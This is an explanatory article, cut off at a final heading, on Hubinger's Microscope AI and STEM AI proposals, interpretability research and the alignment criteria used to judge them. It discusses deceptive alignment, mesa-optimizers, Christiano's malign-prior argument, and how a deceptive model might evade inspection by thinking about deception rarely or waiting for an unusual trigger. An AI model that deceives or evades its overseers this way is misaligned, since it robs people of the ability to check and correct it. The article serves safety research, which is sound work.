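# Microscope AI and STEM AI: two proposals in Evan Hubinger's overview of eleven ways to build safe advanced AI

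## The two proposals and the four criteria Hubinger applied

Microscope AI and STEM AI are two proposals for building advanced artificial intelligence safely. Both use machine learning, in which people set an objective and a training process adjusts a neural network until it does well on that objective. Unlike most plans for advanced AI, microscope AI never lets the system act. People train it to predict data and then study its insides to learn what it has picked up. STEM AI also departs from most plans, by training a system only on science, engineering and mathematics so that it learns as little as possible about human beings.

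Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) evaluates Microscope AI and STEM AI alongside nine other proposals. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He posted the overview on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, on 29 May 2020 and released it as a paper that December. He observed that most earlier writing discussed one proposal at a time, or asked whether the training objective was good but neglected the question of whether training would produce a system that pursued it. He wanted to bring the leading proposals together and ask the same questions of each. He left out plans that do not involve building advanced AI with machine learning, such as a worldwide agreement not to build it.

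Seven of the eleven proposals are recursive, meaning that people use models to help supervise or train other models, or later versions of the same model. Two more train a system with rewards or human feedback and then inspect it. Microscope AI and STEM AI fit neither pattern. All eleven need transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a neural network computes internally. Researchers also call this work interpretability.

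Hubinger warned that he was presenting his own version of each proposal, which its originators might not endorse. This warning has some basis for microscope AI, because he had described the idea a little differently the year before.

### Four criteria

Outer alignment is about whether people would like a system that truly tried to do as well as possible on its training objective. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish has an outer alignment problem, because staff can earn the most by hanging up on every customer. An objective passes Hubinger's test if every model M with the lowest possible loss L(M), the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is at least trying to do what people want.

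Inner alignment concerns the model that training actually produces. Training selects for good behavior on the training examples, but models with quite different inner workings can produce the same behavior. Hubinger illustrated this with a maze in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). A model that solves mazes may have learned rules of thumb for turning left or right, or it may search through the possible paths and pick the best. Hubinger calls a model that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and its goal need not be the exit. If the exits in training all had a green arrow, the model may be looking for green arrows. The case that worries him most is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later.

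The other two criteria concern whether anyone would use the proposal. Hubinger considers a proposal training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. A team that is one month ahead, for example, could not adopt a procedure that delays it by a year. A proposal is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. If it could not, people would use other systems, however safe this one was.

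Hubinger wants a proposal to be both aligned and competitive because it has to lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) for the world as a whole. Doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves other teams building advanced AI in whatever way is easiest. Hubinger gives three ways a proposal might lower the risk. The system could show other developers how to build AI safely, be powerful enough to help with further alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could use it to reduce the risk by other means.

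### The two procedures

To build a microscope AI, people train a predictive model on data they want to understand. During training, they use transparency tools to verify that the model performs no optimization, meaning that it doesn't search for whatever best meets some goal. If they find such a search, they stop. Otherwise, they use the same tools to extract what the model has learned about the data, and they use that knowledge to make their own decisions. If the model predicted how patients respond to drugs, for example, its users would look inside it for the patterns that make its predictions accurate, and a doctor who understood those patterns would choose the drug instead of asking the model what to prescribe.

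In STEM AI, people train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and use transparency tools to ensure that it considers nothing outside those problems. They then use its answers, such as the shape of a folded protein or the proof of a theorem. They inspect the model only as a safety check and don't have to extract its knowledge by hand.

Microscope AI avoids agents, systems that choose actions for their effects on the world, but its predictor could still learn a great deal about how people think if it trained on news reports or private letters. STEM AI avoids human modeling, a system's detailed internal knowledge of how people think and behave, chiefly because a system without it would be much worse at tricking anyone. A STEM AI may still be an optimizer, however, since even a model that knows only chemistry can search for whatever best meets a goal. Hubinger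 left open whether developers should forbid all such search or allow it in a restricted form.

### Where the ideas came from

Hubinger took microscope AI from Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability. Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), written after much discussion with Olah, lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in order of importance. First, inspecting a system could catch faults before its release. Second, interpretability could let engineers design networks deliberately instead of by trial and error. Third, it could provide feedback on how a model reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Fourth, developers could build microscopes instead of agents. Olah expected agents to be more competitive, but he objected that people in AI safety had simply accepted that someone must build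 them.

Hubinger illustrated the alternative with Google Translate. The service's whole value to users is its translations, but to translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, which users never see. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge, letting a linguist study it directly without asking for a translation. He used this example to distinguish microscope AI from "tool" or "oracle" AI, which is useful for its outputs.

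The idea behind microscope AI predates its name. In an earlier essay, Olah compared pictures of a network's internal representations to the view through a telescope, from which the viewer learns something about the instrument and perhaps more about the stars. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) proposed interfaces that let people work with the representations inside machine learning models as new tools for reasoning. Hubinger credited microscope AI to Olah alone in the Future of Life Institute interview, but Olah commented under the 2019 account that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea and that Nick Cammarata, another interpretability researcher, had coined the term.

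In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), insights from the model could inform action through a human or "in some automated way", whereas in the 2020 overview they guide human decisions. The overview also adds a check that the model performs no optimization. Readers in 2019 wondered why the model had to be a predictor. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards for its actions, also builds up knowledge, and people could inspect it after training without ever connecting it to anything. Olah preferred predictors because he thought such agents posed a much wider range of accident risks.

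Hubinger names no earlier author for STEM AI. He refers readers to an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant for the case against human modeling.

### The verdicts

Hubinger judged each proposal on each criterion as follows.

| Criterion | Microscope AI | STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Probably fails in the limit | Probably fails in the limit |
| Inner alignment | Sidesteps many of the worst problems; feasibility open | Possibly easier than usual; the right condition to enforce is unclear |
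| Training competitiveness | Likely for the predictor; unknown for reading out its knowledge | Unknown |
| Performance competitiveness | The biggest question mark; promising for a few high-level decisions | A major sticking point; potentially huge technical benefits, poor for alignment work |

Hubinger thought that both proposals probably fail on outer alignment, microscope AI because of an argument that perfect prediction would involve deceptive optimization, and STEM AI because the best possible problem-solver would acquire goals that set it against people. He saw their advantage in inner alignment. Developers who rule out all search inside a microscope AI don't have to ask whether the search has a good goal, and the absence of human modeling could make harmful optimization in a STEM AI easier to prevent. Since real training never produces a perfect predictor or the best possible problem-solver,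 success with inner alignment might be enough to make either system safe.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger gave a milder reason for the failing mark on microscope AI. He said that a model that only predicted things would not be doing anything good for the world. This objection about usefulness is weak, because people using microscope AI want only the model's knowledge.

### Objections to the criteria

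Rohin Shah, who summarized the overview for his Alignment Newsletter, doubted that optimal behavior was the right way to judge outer alignment. He wrote that optimal behavior in the real world can be strange in ways that may not matter. Arguably, the optimal policy for any loss function is to hack the loss so that it is always zero. If Shah is right, every objective fails under this test, and the two failing marks in the table don't reflect anything specific to these proposals.

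Hubinger had defended his choice that January. He granted that no practical training run reaches perfect loss, but argued that developers will keep pushing systems closer to it. An objective that tracks human wishes well at today's level of optimization may stop doing so when optimized harder, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. An objective that is still good at perfect loss is less prone to this. He had also told another reader that he would count hacking as an outer alignment failure, because the ways a model can hack a loss are part of that loss's specification. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't resolve Shah's difficulty, since few objectives would meet that standard.

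Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021) accepts the definition of outer alignment but disputes Hubinger's ratings. Hubinger had rated a proposal that trains a model to imitate people as probably outer aligned, yet imitating a person amounts to predicting what the person will do and then doing it. If prediction makes a proposal fail, imitation should fail too. Finnveden thought neither had to fail. A model that answers every STEM question correctly has no room to work against anyone, because any change to its answers would make one of them wrong. He reached the same conclusion about some forms of microscope AI, except for models whose predictions can influence the events they predict. The remaining danger is a model that only looks optimal, doing well in training and deliberately going wrong afterwards. Finnveden classifies this as an inner alignment problem,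 so his argument changes the outer alignment ratings without making either proposal safer.

He also noticed that the definition fits microscope AI badly, because it covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while the users of a microscope care about the model's internal structure. One could apply the definition to the whole system, including the people who study the model, or conclude that the standard definition is useless for this proposal.

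One reader objected in the comments to separating training competitiveness from performance competitiveness, arguing that more training keeps improving performance, so both criteria measure how efficiently resources are turned into results. The reply was that performance eventually levels off in most training setups, as the playing strength of the game program AlphaZero did, and that further gains need better algorithms. The objector accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and gave better results. Someone else added that developers pay for training once but have to put up with weak performance for as long as they use the system.

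Spending does not remove the limits of microscope AI and STEM AI, because those limits come from their design. A model that people only inspect cannot run a factory from second to second, however long they train it. Training a STEM AI on more mathematics problems will not give it the knowledge of people that its developers meant it to lack. The objector does have a point about systems that differ mainly in size.

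## Microscope AI, first step: training a predictor that does not plan

The case for starting with a predictor is that it may never model how its outputs affect people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment under Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views. A system that does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs can't choose those outputs to manipulate or deceive. Whether a question-answering system models these consequences depends on its design, but every agent has to, because even a robot vacuum cleaner has to model what its motor commands will do.

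Other commenters doubted that this gives much protection. People could inspect a disconnected agent too, so the case for a predictor must depend on what training puts into the model. One commenter warned that even a disconnected computer could be dangerous, since information in the learned parameters might manipulate the researchers who find it. Byrnes half-joked about training the model under encryption in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging it out. Even then, he thought, an ambitious misaligned system could have left booby traps on its hard drive. Another suggestion was to train the system on an abstract game and tell it nothing about our universe, so that it couldn't tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would be far less useful, because such a model would know nothing about the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

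### The malign-prior argument

Hubinger's doubt about outer alignment comes from an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2016 blog post. The argument concerns an ideal predictor that nobody could build. Mark Xu works through it in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The ideal predictor considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has weight 2^−ℓ(p). The probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

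P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p that print x

This is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. After seeing 0101, the predictor compares the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011, and the ratio gives the odds for the next bit. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that takes billions of years counts for more than a slightly longer one that runs fast.

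Suppose someone uses this predictor to forecast what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates the person and the room, while another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard within it. The second may well be shorter, because simple laws and a simple starting state could take fewer bits to write down than the contents of a room.

A third program simulates a universe with simpler laws than ours, where intelligent life has evolved and is simulating our world. If its inhabitants work out that their universe is simple, they can infer that it has weight in the universal prior, and that anyone who relies on this prior is partly relying on them. They then have a reason to predict our data correctly for a long time, while less accurate programs drop out. Christiano calls the prior malign because, when an important decision comes up, they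 can supply a false prediction that serves their own goals.

Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and later cheat without anyone writing the cheating into it, because the inhabitants arrive at it by their own reasoning. The program would still have to specify their universe, but he guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough. The observations that lead up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the program might be little longer than one that only predicts honestly.

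Cole Wyeth once rejected the argument but concluded in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that it has no obvious logical flaw. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that the predictor is running on a computer in the world, and Wyeth thinks this mistake could allow manipulation. He still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care very much about universes they can never visit.

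The argument matters for microscope AI because Hubinger judges outer alignment at the lowest possible loss. He thinks perfect prediction would require something like reasoning with the universal prior. If that prior is malign, the perfect predictor is too, which is why he says microscope AI fails on outer alignment.

Hubinger gives two reasons why this may not matter. First, the argument relies on a limit that no computer can reach, and approximations that run in a realistic amount of time could be completely fine. Second, the developers plan to check the model for optimization, and a successful check would prevent the problem whatever the theory implies. The first reason is stronger today because nobody yet has tools for that check. Using the model as a microscope also gives some protection. People don't act on its predictions, so a manipulator couldn't harm them with a false prediction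 at a crucial moment and would have to work through the knowledge they read out of the model.

### Where modeling becomes optimization

The more practical difficulty is that modeling and optimization may be inseparable even in principle. Hubinger points out that some questions about the world are questions about what is best. A model that can say which action would be best for a given agent in a given situation probably finds the answer by some kind of optimization. A "pure" world model would have to exclude such questions, estimate the answers without optimizing, or handle them in a way known to be safe.

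Suppose people train a model only to predict a strong chess player's moves. It can predict the moves in familiar openings from memory. But in a new position, the player may sacrifice a queen to force checkmate four moves later, and the model can't reliably predict the sacrifice unless something inside it finds the checkmate. Although training rewards the model only for matching the player, not for winning, a sufficiently accurate model would contain a method for finding winning moves.

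How much search is needed to predict a player's moves depends on the player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict the moves of human players at particular skill levels. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%. Adding tree search, which explores possible continuations move by move, made its predictions worse. Ordinary players overlook much of what a search finds, so adding search shifts the predictions toward moves they would miss.

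### Planning inside trained networks

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, comes closer to the strong player in the example. It combines a tree search with a neural network that proposes moves, and training teaches the network to predict the moves the search prefers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the version of the network that researchers have studied, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It takes one board position and gives a probability for every legal move.

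Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined this network with the tree search switched off and found that it had learned to look ahead, although nobody had programmed it to. They chose puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. They replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with its activity from an altered position, and measured how much its choice of move changed. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the best line. A probe, which is a small model trained to read the network's internal activity, could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in these positions.

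*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that other learned preferences can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move, so a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to look ahead. This is a reason not to rely on behavior alone when checking for search. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found signs that Leela's network reasons along several lines in parallel, which a tool that looks only for step-by-step search could miss. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that raising the skill level of another chess network made it use deeper layers, even though its weights stayed the same. That fits the idea that stronger play needs more computation, but using deeper layers does not necessarily mean a longer search.

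Rhyming poetry is a similar test for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could pick a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the network from 30 million features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features led to particular words.

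Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green", the likely final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line, so the plan affected more than the final word.

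Results on open models, whose weights anyone can download, are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But the strength of such evidence depends on what researchers count as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes rhyme information that a probe can detect from rhyme information that the model uses. It counts a site in the model as causally active only if replacing the internal state there redirects the rhyme.

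In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also counted a model as planning only if the planned word shaped the words before it. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model did this consistently, and switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the rest of the second line didn't suit the new rhyme any better than before, so the models had mostly kept track of the rhyme without choosing earlier words to lead to it.

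Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, did not find Anthropic's planning site in four smaller models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. When Jacopin replaced the whole internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. He thinks this limits where the earlier result applies but does not refute it, because his models were far smaller and he had to find features by a different method.

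Jacopin's models are relevant to microscope AI because they were base models, which have learned only to predict text. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further to be a useful assistant, so its planning may not come from prediction alone. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why prediction might produce less planning than reinforcement learning does. During ordinary training, a language model sees the correct text up to each point, even if its own last guess was wrong, so it is penalized little for planning badly. An agent has to continue from its own mistakes. This supports Olah's preference for predictors, but Leela's network is a reason not to rely on prediction to prevent planning, because it learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search.

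None of these experiments found a model choosing its outputs for their effects on people. Leela's network looks for good chess moves, and Claude's plan extends only to the end of the line of verse. But the experiments do cast doubt on the rule that developers should stop if they find any optimization. Applied strictly, the rule would reject a chess network and perhaps a model that can write a couplet. A looser rule could allow a model to represent other people's planning and forbid only planning about the effects of its own outputs. However, a model that writes "like" to make room for "rabbit" could be predicting how a poet plans or planning its own text, and the experiments can't show which.

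### What the check would demand

Even with a clear rule, the developers would need to confirm that a model contains no forbidden search anywhere, which is much harder than finding one mechanism they can understand. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) calls the harder task worst-case transparency and the easier one best-case transparency, and arranges the abilities people would need in eight levels.

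| Level | What people could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Understand how those parts develop during training |
| 3 | Train a model to have such parts without training it to fool the tools |
| 4 | Determine whether a non-deceptive model has some property anywhere inside it |
| 5 | Explain how training gave a non-deceptive model that property |
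| 6 | Reliably train a non-deceptive model to have or lack that property |
| 7 | Detect deception, and how it developed, while the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

Microscope AI needs at least level 4, and Hubinger gives detecting optimization as an example of that level. The rhyme study belongs at level 1. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had no plan in the other half or their tools had missed one. That uncertainty is tolerable in a study of how models write poetry, but it would make a safety check fail, because the check has to establish that planning is absent.

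A deceptive model is hard to inspect because it would be working against the inspection. It could do this without understanding its own weights. Hubinger suggests that it could think about deception very rarely, or resolve to behave well until something strange enough happens. People with only level 4 tools also couldn't tell whether a model was honest, so that their tools would work on it, or deceptive, so that they would need level 7.

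Microscope AI may be able to avoid this problem because deceptive alignment requires optimization. Developers who catch optimization as soon as it appears never have to inspect a deceptive model. Hubinger calls this precursor checking. It works only if the precursor is necessary for deception and the tools find it in time. If a model starts to optimize and becomes deceptive between two inspections, the second inspection may find nothing. Developers would therefore have to check throughout training, not just at the end.

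### Two later proposals that use the outputs

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and other colleagues proposed treating a language model as a predictor of what people would observe under chosen conditions. A user might ask it to predict the text of a paper by a skilled alignment researcher, then read the prediction instead of having to extract knowledge from the network. But a good predictor may predict that an impressive future paper was most likely written by an AI, possibly a hostile one, and reproduce what that AI would write. The researchers therefore try to choose conditions that make a human author more likely.

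Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals of its own, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

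Both proposals can do more than a microscope because people use the predictor's answers directly. A guardrail can check thousands of actions an hour, which nobody could do by studying a network's insides. But a false answer also takes effect at once. Direct use makes it easy to bring agency back, too. A program that uses the predictor to find the likely result of every available action, then takes the action with the best result, is an agent even if the predictor inside it has no goals.

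## Microscope AI, second step: reading out the knowledge and using it

After a predictor passes its safety check, its users still have to find out what it has learned. A trained network stores its knowledge in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Hubinger expected training to be affordable, given how well GPT-2 already worked, but left open how much it would cost to extract the knowledge.

### How researchers read a network

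Researchers start by looking for features, like those for "rabbit" and "habit" in the rhyme study. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If one entry is active mainly when the model processes French text, researchers might label it "French".

That label is a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes such a test. Researchers found a fairly small set of features in a language model's last layers that determine which language it writes in. By changing these features, they could suppress one language and make the model answer in another, whatever the language of the prompt. Changing features that merely tend to accompany French text would not have had this effect.

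So far the researchers have learned about the model, but the purpose of microscope AI is to learn about the data. They have to restate the finding as a claim that doesn't refer to the network, for example that some pattern in the blood is more common in people with a certain disease. Then they have to check the claim on new patients or in a laboratory, because the model may have picked up a quirk of its training records, and studying only the network can't rule that out.

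### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It isn't a microscope AI in Hubinger's sense, because it learned from rewards and searches for good moves. But people who want to learn from it also have to extract its knowledge, and their scores on chess puzzles show whether they have learned anything.

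McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between the network's internal representations and concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They couldn't search for these by name, so they used AlphaZero's choices as a guide.

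In any position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for its activity at the same step of an inferior line. The researchers looked for a vector v, with few nonzero entries, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so v represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of than the alternative. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favored ideas the program had learned late in training.

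Most of the resulting vectors were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether each remaining vector was easier to build from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games or on human games, and dropped another 27.1% because AlphaZero's games didn't give a consistently better fit.

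Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

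| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the center. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

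Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the lesson encouraged them to consider strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, concept examples worked much better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

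The study is also weaker evidence for microscope AI than its scores suggest, because the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. The network's internals helped the researchers group the positions, but nobody managed to state the concepts precisely. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles they discuss at length have in common. A chess player can learn a pattern from examples without naming it, but a doctor who wants to know why a drug works needs an explanation that other people can check.

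### Reading models of proteins and blood

Protein language models learn to predict amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. To predict them well, a model may have to learn which parts of a protein matter for its function. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) introduced ProtoMech, a method for tracing how one of these models, ESM2, reaches its predictions. Their group, the AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech, presents it as a way to turn such models into "digital microscopes".

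ProtoMech trains a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for part of the original network. A transcoder imitates the computation that leads from one point in a network to the next, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point. In the cross-layer version, features from all earlier layers contribute to each layer's output, so researchers can follow a chain of features through the model. In protein kinases, a family of enzymes, a first-layer feature that responds to the amino acid arginine feeds a third-layer feature for a three-letter pattern at the enzyme's active site. Features in the fifth layer then respond to larger parts, including the pocket that holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP.

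The substitute is fairly faithful to ESM2. It scored 0.82 at recognizing protein families, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for ESM2. Its rankings of how mutations affect a protein's function had a correlation of 0.41 with laboratory measurements, compared with 0.50 for ESM2. Circuits of roughly 150 features, less than 1% of the total, kept 79% of ESM2's performance on families, and similarly small ones kept 74% on function. However, these tests left ESM2's attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, unchanged. When the researchers also rebuilt those layers from the substitute's output, errors accumulated and performance fell substantially.

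Tsui and colleagues also amplified selected features to design new protein variants. ProtoMech beat a simpler layer-by-layer method in 71% of comparisons of the best-scoring designs. But the scores came from another neural network, and nobody made the proteins. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) found that changing ESM-2's activity can push it into the same region as random amino-acid sequences, where a trained scorer may still give high scores. Tsui and colleagues allowed at most five mutations per design to keep their scorer reliable, which lowers this risk, but only laboratory tests could show that the designs work.

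The structures they identified inside ESM2 were ones biologists already knew, which is reassuring about the method but adds nothing to biology. The researchers label features by hand, comparing them with existing descriptions of proteins, so a mechanism unknown to science would be the hardest to recognize. An unlabeled feature could still suggest an experiment. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) had already shown how features from protein models can help generate hypotheses.

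Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes closer to a discovery. The paper is about Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that Prima Mente trained on DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Earlier research linked the disease to changes in the chemical marks, so Goodfire's researchers expected the model to rely on those changes. Instead, they traced most of its performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments.

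They then discarded the big model and built a simple statistical classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length. On 25 people from a separate study, it reached an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. Classifiers based only on the chemical marks or only on the cells of origin reached about 0.55. Combining all three kinds of information raised the AUROC to 0.84.

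This case follows the whole procedure, from features inside the network to a claim that people can test without it, but the evidence for the claim is thin. The training data came from 81 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.56 to 0.95, which overlaps widely with the interval for the chemical marks. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says that larger studies are under way. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells interpretability and presents the project with Prima Mente as a customer story. It is also listed among the affiliations on the AlphaZero study.

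### Accurate predictions without the right theory

Even perfect tools can only recover what a model has learned, and a model can predict well without learning the explanation people want. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

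Their method gives a trained model a small amount of new information and examines how it extrapolates. A model that had organized its knowledge around gravity should extrapolate consistently with Newton's forces. Their model predicted planets' paths very accurately but did not extrapolate this way. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the forces it predicted, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the failure occurred even with a model the size of GPT-2 and as many as 20 billion tokens of data, and that its cause remained unclear.

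This is a serious problem for microscope AI, because people need it most where they don't already know the theory. Physicists could see that the orbit model's law was nonsense because they knew the correct one, but nobody has a correct theory of Alzheimer's disease to check against. Extracted knowledge can still be useful, since a doctor can use a reliable warning sign before anyone understands its cause. But someone deciding whether to intervene needs to know what the intervention would do, and a pattern that predicts well in past data may not show this.

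### How far the tools reach

Reading a network takes a lot of computation. ProtoMech needed about 28 million parameters to explain a version of ESM2 with 8 million, and the number of connections between layers grows with the square of the number of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, describes cross-layer transcoders as extremely computationally demanding. Single-layer sparse autoencoders are efficient, but they don't capture how features develop from layer to layer. Crosscoders are a compromise that finds features shared by several layers.

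Reading out the knowledge also takes a lot of labor. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped in 2019 to turn a whole network back into code that people could read. He accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, and that someone might have to inspect every neuron. ProtoMech's creators already consider hand-labeling a bottleneck for a six-layer model and want to automate it. Automation would reduce the manual work, but the people using the microscope would then depend on a second AI system's account of the first.

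Olah also had a conjecture about how the difficulty changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. He expected concepts to become clearer as models grew stronger, up to about human level. He had seen an early part of this trend in image classifiers, where the stronger InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. Beyond human level, he thought concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

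In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its stronger play. This fits Olah's idea that strong play involves unfamiliar concepts, but the study compares layers within one network, whereas his conjecture is about weaker and stronger models. Low accuracy also doesn't show that the deeper concepts are crisp.

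If Olah is right, microscopes become hardest to use just as models start to contain knowledge that people don't have. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can still learn some unfamiliar concepts, but these were four of the best players in the world, and they studied only concepts that had passed strict filtering. Hubinger was more optimistic than Olah about understanding the most advanced models. He thought the decline in interpretability might come from relying on unaided humans, and that people with AI assistance might continue to understand stronger models.

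### Whether microscopes could compete with agents

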